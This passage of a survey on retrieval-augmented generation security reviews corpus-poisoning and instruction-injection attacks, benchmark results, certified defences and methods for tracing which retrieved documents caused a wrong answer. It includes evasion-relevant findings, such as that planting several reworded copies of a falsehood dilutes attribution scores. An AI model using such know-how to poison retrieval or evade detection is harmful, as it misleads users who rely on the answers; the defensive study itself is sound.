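The choice of corpus can hide differences between retrievers. Zhang and colleagues tested the CorruptRAG-AS attack against Contriever, Contriever-MS and ANCE. On the original corpus, the attack success rates were 90%, 99% and 99%, respectively. With five correct texts added per question, they were 15%, 66% and 13%.

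Changing the similarity measure produced the same pattern. Switching from cosine similarity to dot product changed PoisonedRAG's attack success rate on the original corpus by only two percentage points. In the corpus with five added texts, the switch raised CorruptRAG-AS's success rate from 13% to 46% and that of the white-box version of instruction injection from 16% to 38%.

Many poisoning tests also treat each planted document as a single unit, whereas working systems usually split documents into chunks. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question remains after chunking by dividing its best chunk's similarity score by the whole document's score. For PoisonedRAG, the median was about 0.71 with a chunk size of 512 and 0.32 with 128. Pereira and colleagues found almost no difference between chunks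 of 512 and 768 tokens, which doesn't conflict with the drop Nie and colleagues found at smaller sizes. Chunking can weaken only the documents it splits, so benchmarks should report the planted documents' length along with the chunk size.

Nie and colleagues also found that many attacks were much less successful after re-ranking, even when the first search had ranked their documents highly. They explain that re-rankers prefer passages that answer the question directly. The SafeRAG results for lightly edited gold passages show that this preference doesn't always protect the system.

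### Rewriting the question or skipping the search

RAG Security Bench includes a conversational test that rewrites each question using the dialogue. In this test, the attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini was 44% instead of 62% for PoisonedRAG, and 17% instead of 94% for instruction injection.

Rewording alone probably doesn't explain this, because the paraphrasing defence also rewords the question and it left the two ASRs at 62% and 93%. A rewrite based on a whole conversation may change the question more. The earlier turns may also have helped by containing hints, since a language model wrote the conversations from the question and its correct answer.

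Zhang and colleagues also ran the attacks against six more elaborate RAG systems. The table gives the ASR for four of them, followed by accuracy on the original Natural Questions corpus.

| System | What it does differently | PoisonedRAG | Instruction injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | | 62% / 27% | 94% / 2% |
| Adaptive-RAG | Uses a classifier to decide whether a question needs a search | 55% / 27% | 94% / 3% |
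| IRCoT | Keeps searching until its response contains an answer | 60% / 27% | 94% / 3% |
| SuRe | Summarises the evidence for several candidate answers, then picks one | 48% / 34% | 67% / 22% |
| FLARE | Searches only if the generator's first answer has a low probability | 11% / 65% | 4% / 67% |

FLARE resists these attacks mostly by answering without retrieved documents. Adaptive-RAG can also skip retrieval, but this option barely helped, presumably because its classifier sent nearly every question to the retriever.

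Skipping the search lowers accuracy when the documents are good. In the corpus with 30 correct texts per question, FLARE answered 76% of the questions correctly and plain RAG answered 90%, even though instruction injection never succeeded against FLARE and succeeded on 8% of questions against plain RAG. FLARE would presumably do even worse on private records that were not in the generator's training data, unless it triggered a search.

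### Different generators

The model that writes the planted documents can matter more than the generator that reads them. With the same generator, PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) was 62% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the documents, 73% with GPT-4.1-mini, 79% with GPT-4 and 84% with GPT-4.1. When Zhang and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 as the writer and changed the generator, the ASR stayed between 81% and 84% for four OpenAI models.

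Generators from different companies varied more. Zhang and colleagues compared ten models and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much more resistant to attacks than the others, especially to those that aim for a chosen wrong answer. Pereira and colleagues found that the attack success rate was 17 points higher with GPT-OSS-120B than with Llama 4 Scout. GPT-OSS-120B's refusal rate was also 8 points lower, so some of its extra wrong answers may have replaced refusals.

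GPT-4.1's low attack success rate was again misleading in the conversational test. Instruction injection succeeded on only 4% of questions, but only 10% of the model's answers were correct.

Small generators can give the attacker's answer even when most of the prompt is clean. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) placed one planted document among ten retrieved ones. PoisonedRAG's attack success rate across Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B was still 38% to 40% on Natural Questions and 51% to 61% on HotpotQA.

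None of these three groups tested a generator released in 2026. RAGStress includes one, Opus 4.6, which coped much better with factually corrupted articles than the older Sonnet 4. This suggests that newer models may be better at rejecting false documents, but RAGStress involves no attacker, so it doesn't measure an ASR. The percentages in this section are therefore poor estimates for a system built on a current model.

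### Repeating published results

BadRAG, like Phantom, is a trigger attack that did much worse in RAG Security Bench than in its original paper. Its ASR on Natural Questions was 35%, and Zhang and colleagues again traced most of the difference to the similarity measure. When they ranked documents by dot product, BadRAG reached 81% on Natural Questions and 72% to 77% on two other question sets. Phantom again reached 97% on those two sets. The original results may well be right, but they don't carry over to systems that use cosine similarity.

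PoisonedRAG can't be rerun exactly because its original tests used PaLM 2, which is no longer available. Zhang and colleagues used the original code to test twelve further combinations of writer and generator. The black-box version's highest attack success rate was 85%, against 97% in the original paper. They suspect the choice of models explains the gap, but the questions and scoring method also differed, and nobody can fully separate these causes without PaLM 2.

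Results for defences can be just as hard to repeat. Quan and colleagues tested InstructRAG and AstuteRAG with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, and so did Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*. These are the accuracies without any attack:

| System | Quan and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71% | 61% |
| InstructRAG | 72% | 38% |
| AstuteRAG | 69% | 48% |

InstructRAG does not lower the score of an unattacked system in the first set of results, but it lowers it by 23 points in the second. The two groups retrieved different numbers of documents (ten and eight), and they may also have used different questions, prompts and versions of the model. Whatever the reason, a defence's effect on an unattacked system in one paper is not a reliable estimate of its effect elsewhere, even when the names of the model and the dataset match.

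### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark runs a fixed list of attacks. If T is that list and A is the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, then

highest ASR in T ≤ highest ASR in A.

An attacker can use documents that aren't in the benchmark, so the worst benchmark result is only a lower limit on what the attacker could achieve. The system's owner needs an upper limit. Further tests on the same documents don't show how hard it is to find others that a filter would miss. In general, attacks redesigned for a particular pipeline or defence did better than unmodified ones, slightly in Quan and colleagues' tests and substantially in Nie and colleagues'.

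Even a test with adaptive attacks covers only the adaptations that somebody thought of. Its results also depend on how much access the attacker has. Quan and colleagues' attackers knew the defence's algorithm but couldn't query the model inside it, and the paper leaves attackers who can query the model as an open problem.

### Guarantees against a limited number of planted documents

Certified robustness replaces testing against a list of attacks with a proof, typically that some property of the system will hold as long as no more than a stated number of the retrieved documents are corrupt. The property and the proof's other assumptions differ a great deal between defences.

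RobustRAG's guarantee comes from having a separate answer for each document, and a simple vote is enough to explain the idea. Suppose a system retrieves ten documents about the bridge that opened in 1932. Seven of the separate answers are 1932, one is 1923 and two are "I don't know". An attacker who wants the answer 1923 can replace r of the ten documents. In the worst case, every replacement removes a vote for 1932 and adds one for 1923:

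votes for 1932 = 7 − r

votes for 1923 = 1 + r

With r planted documents, the correct answer wins if 7 − r is greater than 1 + r, so r must be less than 3. It wins by five votes to three when there are two planted documents, but three produce a tie at four votes each, so the guarantee no longer holds.

However persuasive a planted document is, it can change only its own vote. The margin does matter, because a single planted document could have reversed the original vote if it had been five to four. The vote also protects whatever answer was winning before the attack, even if that answer was wrong.

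Reading documents separately is a handicap when a question requires facts from more than one of them. Quan and colleagues measured accuracy without an attack for an undefended system, RobustRAG and their own RAGSentinel, in that order in each cell:

| Generator | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 71% / 64% / 69% | 73% / 57% / 68% | 82% / 87% / 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% / 67% / 71% | 76% / 55% / 61% | 86% / 79% / 72% |
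| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69% / 63% / 63% | 71% / 55% / 69% | 77% / 76% / 74% |

With 100 questions per cell, differences of a few points mean little. But RobustRAG lost 16 to 21 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and much less on the other two sets. It also took 2.4 to 3.6 seconds per question, compared with about half a second for the undefended system.

RAGSentinel filters the documents before the generator sees them. A second model encodes the question alone and then together with each document, and the filter discards documents whose effect on the encoding differs from the majority's. Quan and colleagues prove that only clean documents get through if three main conditions hold. Planted documents must make up less than half of those retrieved, the clean documents must have similar effects on the encoding, and the planted ones must be far enough from the clean ones.

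This guarantee is weaker than one based on voting because whether planted documents meet the distance condition depends on what the attacker writes. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that not every false document will meet it, and their results suggest that some didn't. With one planted document in ten, RAGSentinel's ASR was 3% to 11%, and it closely tracked the share of planted documents that the filter missed. Target answers began to outnumber correct ones at four or more planted documents, although four out of ten is less than half.

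PRA-RAG's guarantee applies to a vector and does not extend to the generator's answer. The method forms groups of retrieved documents, turns each group into a vector, and picks a group whose vector lies close to more than half of the others. It then combines the documents in that group into one vector for the generator. Tan and colleagues prove that planted documents can change the selected vector by no more than a certain angle. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit under PoisonedRAG was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Since vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, a change of 70 degrees could be a large change in meaning. The measured ASR in this test was only 1%, but the proof does not guarantee that rate.

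PRA-RAG also requires more than a simple majority of clean documents, because more than half of the groups it forms must contain no planted document. Eight documents make 56 groups of three. One planted document leaves 35 clean groups, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee covers only one planted document out of eight. Tan and colleagues describe their main tests as poisoning 20% of eight documents, which is 1.6 documents, so it is unclear whether those tests meet the condition. Without an attack, the method lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 1 point with Mistral-7B and 14 points with Vicuna-7B.

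All three guarantees depend on how many planted documents reach the prompt. A guarantee for one or two planted documents does not hold against an attacker who can get five into the prompt. Tan and colleagues argue that poisoning a large share of the retrieved documents would be impractical for an attacker, but on the original Natural Questions corpus, planted documents filled nearly the whole prompt. Their assumption is more plausible when the owner controls who can add documents, or when many correct documents compete for each question.

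### A case from a deployed system

Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 BBC report about errors in Google's AI search answers, which had suggested putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Some of this advice apparently came from a Reddit joke and a satirical article. Although there was no attacker, the case is evidence that unreliable web pages changed the answers of a commercial product in public use, which the benchmarks can't show.

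Answers such as the advice to eat rocks spread because they were absurd. They don't provide a failure rate, because they don't show how many similar questions got sensible answers. They may also be unrepresentative of the errors that matter most, since users notice absurd advice much more easily than a wrong opening date for a bridge.

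## What does removing documents reveal about an answer?

The most direct way to find out which documents caused a wrong answer is to remove some and check whether the answer changes, which is called ablation.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite* that removing documents can reveal which ones an answer depends on, even when nothing in the prompt supports the answer. If a generator misreads a document, a search for supporting text may find nothing, but removing that document should still change the answer.

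The five-document bridge example shows how the main methods differ. In it, the generator gives the wrong year, 1923, if and only if the prompt contains at least one of the two false documents, D and E. For any set S of documents, let v(S) be 1 if the generator answers 1923 when given S, and 0 otherwise.

With a real model, v is usually the probability that the generator would give its original answer again. The tester can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, without generating new text. For models that don't provide these probabilities, *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how closely the wording of the new answer matches the original.

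### Removing one document at a time

Leave-one-out scores a document by the change in v when that document alone is missing:

leave-one-out score of i = v(all documents) − v(all documents except i)

For D this is 1 − 1 = 0, because E still causes the error. E also scores 0, and so do A, B and C. The scores are accurate, since removing D alone wouldn't fix the answer, but they don't separate the two false documents from the three true ones.

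The opposite test puts each document in the prompt by itself. D and E then score 1, and the true documents score 0. The test works well here but fails when the generator has to combine documents. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one text states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither text alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie, so both score low. Leave-one-out would identify both, because the inference requires both texts.

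Leave-one-out needs one run of the model per document, plus one for the full prompt. That is few runs for five documents but many if each "document" is a single token in a long prompt. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all the scores with a number of runs that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. For an error of about ε, the number of runs is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs.

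Their guarantee requires "stability". They suppress tokens by varying amounts instead of deleting them, and write the measured quantity as a Taylor series in those amounts. Stability means that the higher-order terms, which include the interactions between tokens, shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues found patterns consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. But even a perfect estimate would give D and E a score of 0, because that is their true leave-one-out score.

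### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Here the players are the documents, which are added one at a time to an empty prompt. A document's Shapley value is the average change in v from adding it, over all possible orders.

D changes the answer only if it goes in before E, which happens in half of the orders. D and E therefore score 0.5 each, and the true documents score 0. The usual formula gets the same result from subsets:

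Shapley value of i = sum over every set S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of documents and |S| is the number in S. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the documents in S come before i. Adding D raises v by 1 for the eight sets that are empty or contain only true documents, and leaves it unchanged for every set that contains E. The empty set has a weight of 1/5, the three single documents have 1/20 each, the three pairs have 1/30 each, and the set of all three has 1/20. These weights add up to 1/2.

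*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, a 2025 paper on sharing revenue among documents, lists four conditions that only the Shapley value meets in full. The scores must add up to the total value, documents that contribute equally must score equally, and a document that never changes the value must score 0. The fourth, linearity, allows scores from several questions to be added together.

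The scores add up to v(all documents) − v(no documents), which is 1 − 0 = 1 in the bridge example. If the generator had learned 1923 in training and gave that answer without any documents, the total would be 0, even though D and E agree with the answer.

A Shapley value doesn't show how documents work together. Suppose the rule changed, so that the generator answered 1923 only when D and E were both present. Each document's scores would be:

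| Score for D, and also for E | Either one is enough | The generator needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Alone in the prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If either document alone can cause the error, the corpus owner has to remove both, but if the error occurs only when both are present, removing one is enough. The two tests that take little compute distinguish these cases and the Shapley value doesn't, so it makes sense to report all three when there are only a few documents.

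An exact calculation needs v for every subset of the documents. Five documents have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, and twenty have 2²⁰, or about a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies the formula to six documents, which have 64 subsets. For larger sets, researchers usually sample random orders and average the changes in v, which takes about one run per document for each order.

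*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids most of this computation by changing what v measures. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the sum of its best support scores for each key point. This makes exact Shapley values quick to calculate, but they measure how well a source supports the answer, not whether the generator used it. D and E would score 0.5 each even if the generator had ignored both and answered from memory.

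### ContextCite

ContextCite estimates the effect of each source from a small number of random removals. It works in four steps:

1. Split the context into sources, which are sentences by default.
2. Create 32 altered versions of the context, dropping each source at random with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, calculate the probability p that the generator would give its original answer, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). This quantity can take any value, which suits a linear fit better than a probability between 0 and 1.
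4. Fit the equation below to the 32 results, where xᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if it was missing. The weights w are the scores.

predicted value = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, the context has 98 sentences, so there are far more weights than results and ordinary regression can't find a unique solution. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was often true. In theory, the number of runs has to grow in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that affect the answer.

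Scoring an answer this way takes about 32 times as much compute as generating it, although the runs can be done in parallel. The same runs can also be used to score each statement in the answer separately. Each new answer needs a new set of runs, so Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, train a method that uses the model's attention weights to predict the effects of removal with less compute.

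For the bridge example, we can work out a plain least-squares fit to v, without the logarithm or the penalty, by hand. The answer is always 1923 when D is present. Without D, it is 1923 only if E is present, which is half the time. D's weight is the difference between the average values of v in these two cases, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. E's weight is also 0.5, the true documents have weights of 0, and b is 0.25.

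| False documents in the prompt | Predicted v | Actual v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | 0 |
| One | 0.75 | 1 |
| Both | 1.25 | 1 |

The linear model's weights identify the right documents, but every prediction is wrong by 0.25. Once one false document has changed the answer, adding the second has no effect, but a linear model must give each document the same effect whether or not the other is present. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, found that a model with interaction terms had a 25% higher correlation with true leave-one-out results than linear models did. They measured the influence of training tasks, so the gain for documents could be quite different.

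### Several copies of one falsehood

Poisoning tests often plant five documents per question, and any one of them may be enough to produce the target answer. If m identical documents each cause the error alone, their individual scores are:

| Identical false documents | Leave-one-out | Shapley value (1/m) | Linear weight (1/2ᵐ⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
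| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The linear weight shrinks fastest because a copy matters in a random removal only if all the other copies are missing. With five copies, the other four are all missing in 1/16 of cases.

An attacker who plants several copies to make an attack more reliable therefore makes each copy harder to find. A fixed threshold would be risky, since a filter that used linear weights and flagged every score above 0.1 would catch a single planted document but miss all five copies. Ranking the documents is safer because the copies still score above documents with no effect, but random error can easily hide a weight of 0.06. In this simple example, there is a 36% chance that none of 32 random versions leaves out all five copies. Every run then gives 1923, so the linear model cannot detect the copies' effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect their linear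 model to be less reliable when many sources contain the same information.

Removing all five copies at once avoids the problem, because the answer then changes. An investigator could group documents that make the same claim and score each group as one document. Grouping would be harder against the attack that Lee and Kim tested, because the planted documents word the same claim differently.

### Testing the scores

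With a real generator nobody knows the true rule, so researchers check whether the scores predict what happens when they remove more documents. One common measure removes the k highest-scoring sources and records how far the answer's probability falls:

top-k drop = log p(answer, all sources) − log p(answer, top k sources removed)

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.09, the drop is log 10, or about 2.3. A bigger drop means the method found more influential sources. For k = 1, leave-one-out always gets the best possible score because it tries removing each source in turn. But if the context contains duplicates, even a perfect method can get a top-1 drop of 0. In the bridge example, the drop appears only when k is at least 2.

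The linear datamodeling score tests how well the scores given to sources predict the effect of removing random sets of them. For each set, the tester adds up the scores of the sources that remain. The result is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer, where 1 means that the two orders match perfectly.

Over all 32 subsets in the bridge example, scores of 0.5 for D and E have a rank correlation of 0.82 with the actual answers. The correlation would also be 0.82 if the generator needed both documents, so a high correlation doesn't show whether it needs both or just one. If all five documents were identical and false, the correlation would fall to 0.31, even though five equal scores would describe their roles fairly.

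Cohen-Wang and colleagues used both measures on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. The generators were Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out, and more runs could improve it. These results are good evidence that a linear model is often accurate enough for ordinary text. The linear datamodeling score somewhat favours ContextCite, because ContextCite learns from the same kind of random removal that the score tests.

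### Checking answers, pruning and finding planted text

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried three uses for the scores. In one, they gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, this check separated right answers from wrong ones better than showing the model the whole context again.

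Cohen-Wang and colleagues also had the model answer again using only the top-scoring sources, the ones that had produced its original answer. This raised the average F1 on both question sets. They explain that a model sometimes finds the right passage but misreads it because of the irrelevant text around it. Removing that text can fix the error, but it can't help a model that relied on the wrong passage.

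Neither use protects against false documents. In the bridge example, the two highest-scoring documents, D and E, fully support the answer 1923, so that answer would pass the check. Pruning would remove the three documents that give the right year.

The poisoning experiment used planted instructions that try to change the model's response, and tested how often ContextCite ranked the planted text first. The paper's main text gives a rate of more than 95% for both handwritten and computer-optimised attacks, but the appendix gives lower figures for two of the three tests:

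| Generator and attack | Cases | Planted text ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, handwritten | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, optimised | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, optimised | 91 | 98.8% | 100% |

Pooling all the cases gives about 95%, mostly because the Llama test is much larger. For the 20 handwritten attacks, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Each context contained one planted instruction, so these tests don't show how well ContextCite would find five documents that make the same false claim.

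ContextCite may have been right in one of the cases counted as failures. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a genuine sentence about a protester's death rather than to the planted text. The model also refused when the planted text was absent, so the genuine sentence probably caused the refusal.

### TracLLM's search through long contexts

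TracLLM reduces the computation needed for scoring by testing groups of texts before individual ones. The user chooses K, the number of texts to find. Suppose K is 5 and the system has retrieved 50 texts. TracLLM keeps halving the collection until it has more than K groups, here eight groups of six or seven texts. It scores each group as if it were one document, keeps the five with the highest scores, and splits each of those in half. After up to four rounds of scoring, five single texts remain.

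The number of runs grows with K log n instead of n, so the search saves the most runs when the context is long. It can use any scoring method. By default, Wang and colleagues score each text with leave-one-out, the single-text test and sampled Shapley values, double the leave-one-out score, and keep the highest of the three.

One variant of the Shapley calculation averages only the largest 20% of a text's contributions, which helps with duplicates. Each of five identical documents changes the answer in one fifth of the orders, so its ordinary Shapley value is 0.2, but the average of its top 20% is 1. With ten copies, that average falls to 0.5. The scores no longer add up to the total, but this matters little if the aim is to find documents rather than divide credit among them.

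The main poisoning test used the black-box PoisonedRAG attack to plant five documents per question. The system retrieved 50 texts and generated answers with Llama-3.1-8B, and each method selected five of the texts. Precision is the share of those five that were planted, and random selection would give about 0.10.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds per answer, Natural Questions |
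|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 33 |
| Shapley, 10 random orders | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 180 |
| Each text alone | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 144 |

Leave-one-out does badly, as expected from the calculation for duplicates. It still beats random guessing, presumably because removing one copy from a real prompt slightly lowers the probability of the false answer. The single-text test is about 80 times faster than TracLLM and almost as precise, because each planted document can usually produce the false answer alone.

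TracLLM has a clearer advantage over the single-text test when there are fewer planted documents or when they jointly cause the answer. With one planted document per question, TracLLM included it among its five choices 92% of the time, compared with 78% for the single-text test. When two planted documents jointly caused the answer, TracLLM found 91% of them and the single-text test found 36%.

More computation closes most of the gap between ordinary Shapley values and TracLLM. With 20 random orders instead of 10, ordinary Shapley matched TracLLM's precision of 0.89 on Natural Questions but took twice as long. On stories averaging about 18,000 words, it took more than 70 minutes per answer, while TracLLM took about 11. Even TracLLM is too slow to run on every answer, and *AttnTrace* (2025) proposes using attention weights as a faster signal for the same task.

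Wang and colleagues also checked whether removing the named texts stopped the attack. With three planted documents per question, removing five texts cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% measured without an attack. On MS MARCO, the rate fell from 39% to 16%, compared with 9% without an attack, so some planted documents probably remained.

K, the number of texts the search names, is a weakness in practice because an investigator doesn't know how many documents the attacker planted. If K is 5 and the attacker planted only one document, at least four of the five named texts weren't planted. If the attacker planted more than five, one search can't find them all. Wang and colleagues suggest removing the named texts and repeating the search until the answer changes. In a test with ten planted instructions, this took 2.1 searches on average and found 80%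 of the passages that contained them.

TracLLM is also proven to find every responsible text in two cases, provided K is large enough and the search uses exact Shapley values. In the first case, any one of the responsible texts is enough to produce the answer, as in the bridge example. In the second, the generator needs all of them. A generator that follows the majority of its documents fits neither case, because one false document could be enough in some prompts and not in others.

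### Limits of removal

Ablation measures how the model behaves on altered prompts, some of which are unlike anything the system would normally receive. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the preceding sentence is about John, deleting "Charlie lives in New York" makes "He" refer to John. Documents depend on each other less than sentences do, so this problem is smaller when each source is a document.

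Removing a document can also affect the answer by moving all the later ones forward, because a model may use the same text differently in a new position. Replacing the removed text with a placeholder would keep the other documents roughly in place. The orders in the Shapley calculation don't correct for this shift, because they determine which documents are present and not necessarily where each one appears in the prompt. To measure how much position affects a score, a tester would have to shuffle the documents and repeat the whole calculation.

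Results also depend on the size of the pieces. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the same long texts, always naming five pieces:

| Each piece is | Precision | Recall | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 100-word passage | 0.84 | 0.70 | 4% |
| A paragraph | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1% |
| A sentence | 0.72 | 0.54 | 1% |

Naming five paragraphs limited precision to about 0.6 because, judging from the figures, only about three paragraphs per text contained planted material. This limit makes paragraphs look much less precise than passages. With all three ways of dividing the text, removing the named pieces cut the attack's success rate from 77% to nearly zero. Precision figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers divided the text in the same way.

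An answer can also depend on a document indirectly. If a response gives a person's year of birth and then their age, the age may follow from the year. Removing the source document then barely changes the probability of the age, because the year is still in the response. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses a similar problem in long conversations by tracing a statement to an earlier turn, and then that turn to its sources. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of true sources that ContextCite found from 41.6% to 85.7%.

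A small effect from removing a document is hard to interpret when the generator may have memorized the answer. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well different scores separate answers that came from the documents from answers that came from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out and similar passage-level methods scored 0.59 to 0.67. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the documents at the token in dispute scored 0.79. A score for a whole passage can therefore miss a difference that is visible at a single token.

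The scores also apply to one prompt, not the whole corpus. If the owner deletes D from the corpus, the retriever will add the document that previously ranked sixth to the prompt, and that document could be another copy of the same falsehood. The owner has to run the search again to find out whether the deletion fixed the answer.

The choice of model also matters. Wang and colleagues applied TracLLM to Google's advice about putting glue on pizza, using 303 comments from the Reddit thread behind it, and it correctly identified the joke comment. But they ran the test with Llama-3.1-8B, so the result strictly shows which comment makes Llama most likely to give that answer. The joke very likely misled Google's system too, but in less obvious cases, different documents could influence the two models.

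An accurate document can cause a false answer. Leung and colleagues' system merged two accurate court judgments and misreported a sentence. Ablation would probably give one or both judgments a high score, and an owner who deleted them for that reason would lose correct information without fixing the generator's mistake.

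## Do attention, activations or citations show which document was used?

Ablation shows what happens when a document is missing, but it takes many extra runs of the generator. Attention weights, other internal values called activations, and citations take almost no extra computation, because the generator can produce them while writing an answer. But a document can receive a lot of attention, or be cited, without having changed the answer.

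### What an attention weight measures

A language model represents each token as a vector and updates that vector layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the vector of a later one. A head gives every earlier token a score β and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(βⱼ) / [exp(β₁) + exp(β₂) + … + exp(βₙ)]

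If three earlier tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Each attention weight describes one step inside one head. By the later layers, the vector of a word in the fifth document also contains information from the first four, so a high weight on that word doesn't show where the information came from. Later steps can also amplify or cancel the head's output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang et al.) cites a study by Jain and Wallace, who found that changing the attention weights often made little difference to a model's output.

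The usual shortcut is to average the attention weights over all heads and all the tokens in a document. Suppose the generator copied the year 1923 from document D. One head gives D a weight of 0.30 and document A 0.05, while another gives D 0.02 and A 0.40. The averages are 0.16 for D and 0.225 for A, so A ranks first even though the year came from D.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues, for example, gave Phi-3.5-mini a football match report and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One attention head attended to the three distances in the report, and two others attended to apparently unrelated words. When averaged over all heads, attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

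Averaging attention over tokens causes a similar problem, because attention often concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops. A document of 100 tokens might have five with a weight of 0.02 and 95 with a weight of 0.0002, for an average of about 0.0012. A document of 20 tokens with a weight of 0.002 each would rank above it, although none of its tokens received much attention.

### Training attention to predict ablation

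AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, replaces the plain average over heads with a weighted sum:

score of a source = θ₁ × (attention from head 1) + θ₂ × (attention from head 2) + …

To find the coefficients θ, they removed random parts of the context 32 times for each of 2,000 training examples, then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the answer's probability changed. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as a single run of the model, whereas ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for each answer.

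On 400 examples from each dataset, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's approach with many ablations, as measured by the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score. This held even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself.

Because AT2 learns from ablations, its scores have a causal meaning that raw attention lacks, but they are still predictions of what removing a document would do. They are most trustworthy for prompts like those in the training data, which contained ordinary documents and no deliberate poisoning.

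### AttnTrace

*AttnTrace* is designed to find planted text, which is harder when copies of a falsehood split the attention between them. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, adding another token with a score of 2 lowers the weight of the first from 0.67 to 0.40. If m tokens have identical scores, each has a weight of at most 1/m. Identical false documents split a Shapley value in the same way.

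The method takes the retrieved documents and the answer, and works as follows:

1. Draw 40% of the documents at random.
2. Run the model on these documents followed by the original answer, and average the attention over all heads and all tokens of the answer.
3. Score each document by the average weight of its five most attended tokens.
4. Repeat this 30 times, add up each document's scores and divide by 30.

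Using only the top five tokens keeps the rest of a document from diluting its score, and the random draws separate the copies. With five planted documents among 50, a draw that includes one of them contains on average only 1.6 of the other four. Chance still affects the scores, because the divisor is 30 however often a document is drawn, so a document that happens to be drawn more often scores higher.

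The table gives each method's precision in the poisoning test that TracLLM also used, with five planted documents among the 50 retrieved.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds per answer, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1.7 |
| AT2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Model's own citations | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.9 |
| Average attention | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
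| TracLLM | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 144 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 8.5 |

AttnTrace was more precise than TracLLM and about 17 times faster. It was slower than testing each document alone in the prompt, but that method works badly when two documents jointly cause an answer. In such cases, AttnTrace found 99% of the planted documents.

AT2 surprisingly scored lower than plain averaging on all three question sets. *AttnTrace* suggests that copies spread the attention and that AT2's coefficients may not transfer to new tasks. Spreading should hurt plain averaging too, so it doesn't explain the difference. Document length might explain it, because AT2 adds up the weights of all the tokens in a document, while plain averaging divides that sum by the number of tokens. AT2 would therefore give long clean documents higher scores relative to short planted ones. In a separate test with planted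 instructions, where every piece of text had 100 words, AT2 beat plain averaging by 10 to 14 points.

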